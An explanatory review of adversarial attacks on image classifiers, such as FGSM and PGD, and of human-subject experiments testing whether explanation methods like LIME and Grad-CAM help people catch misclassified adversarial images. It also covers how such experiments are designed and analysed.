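# Explanations as a safeguard for users facing misclassified adversarial images: the evidence from human-subject experiments

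## Adversarial images, explanations and the user's position

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "jeep" or "ambulance", from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this line of research are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network computes a score for every category, then converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The category with the highest number becomes the label, and that number is the confidence score. Nothing in the computation ensures that labels with a confidence score of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten, even though the score looks like a probability of being right.

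An adversarial image is one that someone has altered with a small change computed to make a classifier mislabel it. People can usually still recognise what the image shows, so one possible safeguard is to have a person check the label before anyone acts on it, with an explanation of the classifier's decision in view. The explanation could expose the error or make the wrong label more convincing, so whether it helps has to be tested.

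*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), a study of how people judge a classifier's mistakes, includes a photograph of a jeep with a red cross in view. The classifier labelled the original photograph "jeep" (the true label), but after an alteration meant to be invisible, it labelled the photograph "ambulance" (the adversarial label).

### Computing the change

Training adjusts a network's internal weights so as to lower its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the true label a high score and large when it does not. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels, to raise the loss. Stock and Cisse define the adversarial version $\tilde{x}$ of an image $x$ as $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that attains

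$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(g_\theta(x + \delta), y)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $g_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The attacker wants the image with the largest loss among all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. A common distance is the max norm ($p = \infty$), under which no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The formula limits the size of the change but doesn't account for human vision, so the change is invisible only if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

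The exact maximum is hard to find, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut. They treated the loss as if it rose in a straight line around $x$, which reduces the attack to a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(g_\theta(x), y))$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ is the rate at which the loss would rise as one pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value goes up or down by $\epsilon$. In the jeep picture, some pixels would become slightly brighter and others slightly darker. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

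The number of pixels helps explain why such a slight change can flip a label. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. The most effective perturbation shifts this sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with $n$, while the change to any one pixel stays at $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$, the setting in their ImageNet illustration, the shift is about $1{,}054m$ (calculated here from their formula). Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

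The wrong labels often come with high confidence scores, so a user who relies on the score to spot errors may miss them. On handwritten digits, with a far larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial images at an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single step relies on the straight-line approximation over the whole distance $\epsilon$, but the approximation may not hold that far. Iterative FGSM takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), also iterative, typically starts from a random point near the original and moves the image back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

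Stock and Cisse used the iterative method, with at most ten steps of size 0.001. The attack only had to raise the loss for "jeep", without aiming for a particular wrong label, and the picture ended up classified as "ambulance". The new label in such an attack is quite likely one that something in the picture, such as a red cross, already supported. An explanation of the label can then show real objects as evidence for it.

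Adversarial images differ in how much processing they survive. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) prepared images for a user study in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, they found that most images from weaker attacks were classified correctly again after being saved as JPEG files. So they used PGD with 40 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 16/255, about 6% of a pixel's range. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) fed adversarial images to a classifier through a phone camera, and it still mislabeled very many of them.

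### Natural adversarial images

Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that a classifier mislabels. The relevant collection here is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded tagged photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them, a 50-layer image network from the widely used ResNet family. They removed every image that either version labelled correctly or for which either gave the true label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after this step, and 80 remained after a further cut to vary the errors and a selection by hand.

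The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 categories, which the researchers chose so that mix-ups would be obvious, such as labelling a Persian cat a candle. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of the images right, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on standard photographs of the same categories. The researchers estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The filter selected for low confidence in the true label but set no minimum for the wrong one, so some of the errors may not be very confident. The difficulty also depends on the classifier, as the best network in the paper, which has a different design, got 28.2% right.

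The errors also have different causes from the jeep's. Hendrycks and colleagues trace many of them to backgrounds, colours and textures. For example, their classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that counted most towards a label, can reveal such a cause by highlighting the snow. In the altered jeep picture, the cause is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and the red cross was already there before the attack, when the label was still correct. Results about natural adversarial images may therefore not apply to perturbed ones, or vice versa.

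### How the explanations work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that needs no access to the inside of the classifier. For the altered jeep, LIME tests the classifier on variants of the picture.

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. One patch might hold the red cross, another a stretch of bonnet.
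2. The program makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches switched off (greyed out), and records the classifier's score for "ambulance" on every copy. Stock and Cisse used 1,000 copies.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from the list of patches that are on or off. The fit minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - w \cdot z')^2$, where $z$ is a copy, $z'$ its on/off list, $f(z)$ its score, $w$ the patch weights and $\pi_x(z)$ a factor that counts copies more heavily the closer they are to the original.
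4. The user sees the patches that contribute most to "ambulance", eight of them in Stock and Cisse's study, without the rest of the picture.

For the altered jeep, the remaining patches include the red cross. Any patch that lowers the score for "ambulance" stays hidden, so the user sees the evidence for the label but not the evidence against it. LIME can also express only what depends on which patches are present. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it could not explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and an adversarial perturbation is also a property of the whole picture. The way the image is divided into patches is also a choice, which researchers still study. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) evaluates several segmentation strategies for document images.

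Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses the network's internal values. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and preserves roughly where in the picture it occurred. Grad-CAM takes the raw score $y^c$ of a chosen category $c$ and computes how strongly it depends on each feature map $A^k$, averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

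$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Enlarging the result to the size of the picture gives a heatmap of the regions that raise the score for $c$. The heatmap is blurry because the grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the two networks whose grid size the researchers report.

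The choice of $c$ matters a great deal. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat until a classifier labelled it "airliner" with confidence above 0.9999. The heatmaps for "boxer" (the dog) and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, and they took this as a sign of robustness to adversarial noise. But anyone who asks for the "boxer" map already knows the picture contains a boxer. A user who has only the classifier's output gets the map for "airliner", just as the user looking at the jeep gets the map for "ambulance".

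*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) describes Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the smooth mask of a fixed area, say 5% of the picture, that gives the highest score for the chosen label when only the part under the mask remains. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the pixels and summed the four masks, so the brightest spots in their heatmaps are those included even in the smallest mask. For "ambulance", one would expect the smallest mask to cover the red cross.

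A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the user training images instead of a heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues described each image by the values in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, measured the straight-line distance between these descriptions, and showed the three closest training images from the predicted category. For the jeep, the user would see three ambulances, because the search excludes jeeps even if hundreds of them are closer. How plausible the label looks then depends largely on which ambulances are in the training set. Three white vans would make the mismatch plain, but an army vehicle with a red cross on its side would make the label look sensible.

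In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) instead used a simulated learner to select their examples. They showed sets of two images from the predicted category and two from an alternative, chosen so that the learner would infer the classifier's label with a probability above 0.8.

### What the user has to go on

The typical user in these experiments is a layperson who sees a picture, a label, sometimes the confidence score, and perhaps an explanation, but not the unaltered original. Nguyen and colleagues also did not tell participants which images were adversarial. Users can still judge the picture by eye, since the attack does not target human vision. The explanation therefore seems superfluous, because someone who recognises a jeep can reject the label "ambulance" without a heatmap.

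Explanations could still help when the image is ambiguous, as with a vehicle and a red cross, or when the user lacks the knowledge to judge it, as most people do with similar breeds of dog. They could also help when the user has to predict what the classifier will do. Folke and colleagues point out that people tend to assume a classifier shares their perceptions, which makes it hard for them to anticipate errors they would never make themselves.

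The experiments that test explanations directly on adversarial images date from 2018 to 2021, and all used ResNet classifiers. Stock and Cisse, who presented their work at a conference in 2018, used a ResNet-101, Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-34, and Folke and colleagues used a ResNet-50. These networks are now old, and the experiments did not test how people would fare with the mistakes and explanations of current vision models.

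An explanation could help a user notice the classifier's error or lead them to tolerate it. Suppose the screen shows the patch with the red cross and little else. One user thinks that the classifier relied on the emblem and ignored the vehicle, and concludes that the label is wrong. Another thinks that a red cross is a fair reason to say "ambulance", and accepts the label. Both users see the same explanation, and it may accurately show what raised the score.

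Both reactions appear in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues show a picture of an acoustic guitar that a classifier labelled "electric guitar", a mistake LIME traced to the fretboard. They write that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, so that it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted it; afterwards 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations thus helped participants notice the flaw, though under favourable conditions. The participants were graduate students with training in machine learning, the photographs were ordinary ones, and participants were asked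 about the classifier as a whole, not whether to accept a particular label.

Selvaraju and colleagues likewise report that, with Grad-CAM, some of a network's ordinary mistakes "seem justifiable". This is useful to a developer who wants to know why a network fails, but dangerous for someone who has to decide whether the vehicle in the picture is an ambulance, unless that person can find a mistake understandable and still reject the label.

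## How the experiments are designed and what each task measures

Whether an experiment can tell users who merely understand a mistake from users who accept it depends mostly on the question participants have to answer. Researchers have four tasks to choose from. For the altered jeep, which the classifier labelled "ambulance", they look like this:

| Task | Question to the participant | Answer that counts as a success |
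|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Is "ambulance" relevant for this picture? | None; researchers count the yes answers |
| Accept-or-reject | Is this an ambulance? | No |
| Prediction | Did the classifier say "jeep" or "ambulance"? | "Ambulance" |
| Detection | Has someone tampered with this picture? | Yes |

### The four tasks

Stock and Cisse used an agreement task, which is a good test of how plausible a wrong label looks but a poor test of whether a person would catch the error. A high share of yes answers shows only that people find the wrong label reasonable. Someone who recognises the jeep at once may still call "ambulance" relevant because of the red cross.

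Stock and Cisse showed each picture to five people and counted the label as accepted if at least four said yes. This rule can magnify a moderate shift in opinion. If each person has a 50% chance of saying yes, at least four of the five will do so for 19% of the pictures. If the chance is 60%, this rises to 34% (calculated here, assuming that all pictures are equally convincing).

In an accept-or-reject task, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues ran, participants say whether the label is correct, and the researchers compare their answers with the true label. This task comes closest to the job of a safeguard, since a user who rejects a wrong label keeps it from doing harm. But the answers don't show why participants gave them. A participant who rejects "ambulance" because the heatmap looks like nonsense scores the same as one who recognised the jeep. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026),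 in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, also point out that people who follow wrong advice may have overlooked the error, or may have noticed it and relied on the AI anyway. Sometimes the true label is itself debatable. Nguyen and colleagues examined unaltered photographs of medium difficulty that users of nearest-neighbour explanations had misjudged, and found the official label debatable in about 63% of them.

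Folke and colleagues asked participants to predict which of two labels a classifier would give an image. For a misclassified image, the choices were the true label and the classifier's wrong one. For a correctly classified image, they were the true label and a category that the classifier often confuses with it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's output, even when that output was wrong. Folke and colleagues consider the ability to predict errors a prerequisite for effective oversight, and people seem to lack it at first. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, found that participants without an explanation expected the classifier to be right in 73% of trials, although it was right on only 30 of the 89 images.

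A good score in this task doesn't show whether the participant would have overruled the classifier, though. A participant who realises that the red cross misled the classifier chooses "ambulance", but so does one who is convinced by the red cross that the image shows an ambulance. The task also differs from normal use, where the user sees the classifier's label and has to decide whether to believe it.

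None of the three experiments that tested explanations directly on adversarial or natural adversarial images used a detection task, which could have settled a disagreement between two of the research teams about how visible adversarial alterations are. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the traces of their attack were too faint to influence anyone's answers. Folke and colleagues expected people to notice the distortions in many artificially altered images, which is partly why they chose natural adversarial ones. If Folke and colleagues are right, some participants in an accept-or-reject task may reject a label because the picture looks odd, whether or not they see an explanation.

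Being able to detect altered images would only partly protect users. A model can still label an altered image correctly, and it can misclassify a natural adversarial image that no one has altered.

### Better judgment or more rejections

If people reject more wrong labels when they see an explanation, they may have become better at recognising errors, or they may be rejecting more labels of every kind. Researchers need to include correct labels to tell the difference. Stock and Cisse do not report any correctly labelled pictures in their adversarial test, so a change in agreement there could reflect a general tendency to accept labels. Nguyen and colleagues used equal numbers of correctly labelled photographs, misclassified photographs and adversarial images.

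Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight of AI in general, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for several kinds of task. Let $H$ be the share of wrong labels that participants reject, and $F$ the share of right labels that they reject by mistake. Sensitivity ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) are then

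$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a normal distribution below which that proportion lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

The formulas follow from a simple model of the decision. Each label gives the user an impression of how wrong it is, and this impression varies from picture to picture. For right labels, the impressions form a bell curve centred on $-d'/2$. For wrong labels, they form an equally wide curve centred on $+d'/2$. The user rejects a label whenever the impression exceeds a threshold $c$. With $\Phi$ as the inverse of $z$, this gives

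$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

Applying $z$ to both equations and subtracting one from the other gives $d'$, the distance between the two curves. Adding them instead and multiplying by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ gives $c$, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint. The user tends to accept labels when $c$ is positive and to reject them when it is negative.

A hypothetical example shows why experiments need to measure how often users reject right labels as well as wrong ones. Group A sees labels and confidence scores, and rejects 70% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones. Group B also sees explanations, and rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 26% of the right ones.

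| | Wrong labels rejected ($H$) | Right labels rejected ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Group B | 80% | 26% | 1.48 | −0.10 |

Group B catches more errors than group A but is no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. The explanations only made group B more likely to reject labels, and a warning sign next to the screen might have had the same effect.

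Overall accuracy can hide this. If half of the labels are wrong, group A answers correctly in 77.5% of cases and group B in 77%. If two-thirds are wrong, group A scores 75% and group B 78%, so group B looks better despite its slightly lower sensitivity. In Nguyen and colleagues' image set, 300 of the 450 labels are wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would score 67%.

Classifier errors are usually much rarer outside the laboratory. If ten of 1,000 labels were wrong, group A would catch seven errors and reject about 149 correct labels, while group B would catch eight and reject about 257. Group B would therefore raise more than 100 extra false alarms to catch one more error. People might also change their threshold for rejecting a label once they notice how seldom the classifier fails, so the response bias measured in an experiment may not predict the bias in everyday use.

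What counts as a good threshold depends on the classifier. According to a model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral bias works best when the human and the AI are similarly accurate, and a tendency to accept pays off when the AI is the more accurate of the two. During a successful attack the classifier is always wrong, so any additional rejection is a gain, but the same habit costs accuracy on ordinary pictures. (In that paper, a negative $c$ stands for a tendency to accept. The sign is reversed here because $H$ counts rejections.)

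Some evidence suggests that the way an AI presents its advice can move people's threshold without much changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare the theme present. Their $c$ was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI help, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. The type of help had no significant effect on $d'$ or overall accuracy, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would have missed the shift. The result may not carry over to adversarial images, because the task was a word puzzle with ordinary AI errors, and $c$ measured readiness to see a theme rather than readiness to accept the AI's advice.

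Published shares usually describe whole groups rather than individuals. If group members set their thresholds differently, a $d'$ calculated from these shares tends to be somewhat too low, so it is safer to use it to compare groups than to measure how well a typical person discriminates.

### Comparison groups and placebo maps

People can reject many wrong labels without any explanation, so experiments need to measure what an explanation adds. This requires a comparison group that sees the image, the label and the confidence score but no explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues included one. Comparing users with the classifier alone doesn't show whether explanations help. Nguyen and colleagues kept only adversarial images that fooled the classifier, so they counted its accuracy on them as 0%, and anyone who occasionally rejects a label will score higher.

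Before each question, every participant, including those in this group, saw a short definition of the predicted category and three random training images of it, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence score of at least 0.9. For the jeep, these would be three pictures of ambulances. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a nearest-neighbour explanation, with ambulances more similar to the jeep, when people had just seen random ones. Every group also saw the confidence score, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score on a wrong label makes people accept it.

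A heatmap might influence people simply because it looks technical. Experiments can control for this with a placebo, in this case a map that has nothing to do with the classifier. Peters and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which randomly generated heatmaps increased participants' trust in the AI. If a real saliency map has no more effect than an unrelated one, its information about the classifier probably made no difference.

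Nguyen and colleagues came close to such a placebo with salient object detection, in which a separate network marks the most conspicuous object in a picture. The map doesn't depend on the classifier's label, and would probably cover the jeep whether that label was "jeep" or "ambulance". The researchers gave it the same caption as the real saliency maps, so participants believed that it showed what the classifier had relied on. But the map isn't neutral. If it picks out the main object, it contains real information about the picture, and if it highlights something irrelevant, it can make people distrust the classifier for a reason unrelated to the classifier. A random map would avoid the first problem but would do little about the second.

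### Showing the explanation and dividing the participants

Nguyen and colleagues showed the explanation beside the picture. Stock and Cisse showed the eight LIME patches instead of the picture, so the red cross stayed visible while much of the jeep disappeared. More people may then agree with "ambulance" because the explanation persuades them, or because they can no longer see enough of the jeep to object. Showing another group eight randomly chosen patches would have helped to separate these effects. The comparison applies to users who see only the explanation, which would rarely be the case with a real safeguard.

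Researchers also have to decide whether the same people should work with and without explanations. If they do, differences between individuals largely cancel out, and the experiment needs fewer participants. But participants may also remember the pictures, and someone who has already identified a jeep will recognise its bonnet in a fragment. Stock and Cisse waited three days between the test with whole pictures and the test with explanations because they worried that workers who took part in both would give biased answers. The gap weakens memory, but the whole pictures still came first, so any effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of the explanations.

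The usual remedy is to vary the order. Peters and colleagues, who had people judge labels for abstract shapes that they presented as AI advice, tested whether it helps to be able to postpone a judgment. Half of the participants had this option in the first half of the experiment and half in the second. (Only 12 people ever used it, so the test came to nothing.)

Nguyen and colleagues gave each participant only one type of explanation, because switching between types would have complicated the training and the task. Folke and colleagues likewise divided 160 people into four groups, which saw no explanation, saliency maps, examples, or both. Separate groups cannot influence one another, but they may differ by chance, which can matter when each has 40 people.

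### Attention checks and warnings

Some online participants click at random, so researchers try to exclude them. Nguyen and colleagues hid ten check questions among the 40 that each person answered, five with clearly right labels and five with clearly wrong ones. They kept only people who got all ten right in the experiment with everyday objects, or at least eight in the one with dog breeds.

These checks used the same task as the experiment, so they removed people who were bad at it as well as people who weren't paying attention. In the dog experiment, the researchers had used adversarial attacks to produce the five clearly wrong labels, and participants had to reject at least three of them to stay in. The experiment therefore selected participants partly for rejecting adversarial labels, the ability it was meant to measure. If an explanation also misled people on the check questions, the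 group that saw it lost the people it had misled most.

Yang and colleagues excluded participants based on completion time, which does not depend on their answers. The minimum was three minutes for people who saw no explanations and five minutes for those who did, which removed 9 of 50 and 13 of 59 people respectively. This method would not exclude people who guessed slowly. Stock and Cisse instead recruited only workers who held Amazon's "master" qualification for good earlier work. These workers may be more careful than the average user.

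Participants will also behave differently if they know that some pictures are part of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues mixed in the adversarial images without telling participants, which is realistic because attackers don't disclose their attacks. An organisation could still give its staff a general warning. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this kind of measure directly by comparing an instruction to stay sceptical with a neutral one while the quality of mock AI advice declined.

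One recent experiment suggests that a warning may do little while the AI's advice is on the screen. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of sample. In the first phase, people who had been warned that the AI could err misjudged 32% of these samples, compared with 35% for people who had not been warned and 4% for people who worked without the AI. In the second phase, the warned group misjudged 15% and the unwarned group 24%. The AI's errors were ordinary rather than adversarial, and people could judge the samples well by themselves.

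### How many judgments an experiment needs

Explanations may well have small effects, and small effects require many judgments. Suppose that people reject 70% of adversarial labels without an explanation and 75% with one. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, four out of five such experiments would find it at the 5% significance level. The number of judgments per condition is then approximately

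$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25]}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula squares the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

The formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person are not. Someone who tends to trust computers will accept many of the adversarial labels, and someone who knows a lot about dogs will reject many of the wrong breeds. After nine answers from such a person, the tenth is partly predictable, so the researchers learn less from it than from a new person's answer. If a person always gave the same answer, ten judgments would provide no more information than one.

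If each person makes $m$ judgments and the correlation between any two judgments by the same person is $\rho$, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With ten adversarial trials per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the experiment needs about 1,800 judgments per condition, or 180 people. With 40 trials each, about 92 people would be enough, but each condition would still need at least about 63 people however many trials each person completed.

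The actual experiments were smaller than this. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with everyday objects, each condition had 30 to 34 people, who each saw about ten adversarial images. On the same assumptions, a group of 30 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rejection rate rises from 70% to about 82% (calculated here from the published group sizes). An experiment of this size can easily miss a gain of five percentage points, so finding no significant difference does not show that an explanation had no effect.

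Judgments of the same picture are not independent either. A jeep with a large red cross will mislead many people and one with a tiny cross hardly anyone, so a hundred answers about one picture are weak evidence about adversarial images in general. Folke and colleagues used 30 natural adversarial images, and adding more participants would not have made up for an unusual selection. Their analysis gave each participant and each predicted category its own baseline, which accounts for some of this dependence. Nguyen and colleagues compared the groups using one accuracy score per person. That deals with repeated judgments by one person but not with repeated judgments of one picture, although the second problem is smaller in their study because only two or three people in each group saw each picture.

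## What people see in adversarial images without any explanation

Most of the evidence on how well people do without an explanation comes from vision researchers. They wanted to know whether people and neural networks see images the same way, so some of their images differ a lot from the altered jeep.

### Guessing the classifier's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". They then showed participants pictures that had produced such answers and asked them to guess the machine's label. In the first experiment, each of 48 images came with the machine's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. Of the 200 people recruited, 185 remained after exclusions, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

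A computer program evolved those 48 images, rather than altering photographs, to produce patterns that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified as familiar objects. It classified a round golden blob as a bagel, for example. Such an image has no true label, so nobody can catch the error by recognising what it shows. Only three of the eight experiments started from something recognisable: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects, such as an orange with a misleading surface texture.

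Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
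| Evolved patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
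| Objects with altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The share of participants who scored above chance gives a very different impression from the average rate of agreement with the machine. When there were 48 labels to choose from, a participant needed to match the machine on only two of the 48 images to count as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with a single match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people would pass under this rule if they chose labels at random. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half of the images. The average is more useful for judging a safeguard because it estimates how often a user would guess a particular error correctly.

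Agreement also depends heavily on the other labels offered. One of the evolved patterns contains a bright orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess next to three random labels, but Dujmović and colleagues put it next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also show an orange curve. Across ten images tested this way, average agreement was 28.5%, when guessing would give 25%. A separate group who saw random alternatives reached 49.8%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out labels, which works only if the alternatives look different.

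How often people agree with the network also depends on which images are chosen. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the evolved pattern people found most like each category with the one they found least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made static-like images with an iterative gradient attack, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

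Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people tend to see a resemblance to the wrong label if the noise is visible, the image fools different networks, and the network under attack normally recognises pictures about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that each fooled at least nine of ten networks. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were similar. The resemblance therefore seems real but loose. It is also hard to tell how much of the agreement was luck, because participants had to choose an answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a "Cannot tell" button, which separates recognition from lucky guesses.

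Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher perturbations spread thinly over a whole photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, had altered a photograph of a panda until a network called it a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone did not expect anyone to see the gibbon, even with only two labels to choose from. The corner noise was easier to decipher, perhaps because it sometimes looked like a miniature of the wrong object. A person shown the jeep would probably have to guess "ambulance" from the red cross, not from the perturbation.

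Zhou and Firestone's participants also knew that the machine's answers were surprising, so they only had to work out which mistake it had made. A user first has to suspect a mistake, and people without an explanation in Yang and colleagues' experiment usually did not suspect one.

### Do perturbations mislead people as well?

A person checking a label is a poor safeguard if the attack also affects the person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Their 38 participants sorted pictures into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Under these conditions, people sometimes made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small additional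 effect could show up.

The researchers computed the perturbations against ten networks together, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to affect a new one, and possibly a person. They also gave each network an extra layer that blurs the picture, roughly as the eye blurs things away from the centre of vision. In the main comparison, no pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, twice the limit in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. People could see the change on the screen.

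Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested a version of each picture with the perturbation flipped upside down. A flipped perturbation has the same size and almost the same statistical properties, but it no longer lines up with the cat's ears or the outline of the snake. Two test networks that had played no part in computing the perturbations changed their answer on fewer than 1.5% of the flipped images, while the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. If people make more mistakes with the upright version, the likely reason is how the perturbation fits the picture, not noise alone.

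*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) presented the experiment again with effect sizes. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, and the standardised difference, Cohen's $d$, was 0.66. Not everyone showed the effect; with cats and dogs, for example, 22 of 35 people did worse on the upright perturbations.

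In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, and the perturbation was slightly stronger, with a limit of 40. For example, they might have to label an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories, they chose the target of the attack more than half the time. Poorer image quality alone would not explain a preference for one wrong answer over the other.

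The effect matters less when people can take their time. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally did not change what an unhurried viewer sees. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit, and participants misjudged 13.5% of the adversarial images, compared with 8.9% in the comparison condition. The researchers acknowledge that such a strong perturbation may have covered important parts of the picture. Participants still judged most of the adversarial images correctly, though they had only two answers to choose from.

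Veerabadran and colleagues then turned to weaker perturbations, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the same scale. Participants saw two versions of one picture for as long as they liked and said which looked more like, say, a cat. There were three such experiments, each with nearly 400 people:

- In one, both versions showed a cat. The researchers had altered one to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
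- Another used a picture of something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right.
- In the last, the two versions had perturbations towards different categories, such as "cat" and "truck". Some blocks of trials asked for the more cat-like version and others for the more truck-like one.

The last design is the most convincing because participants gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question. A preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain that. But some of the questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

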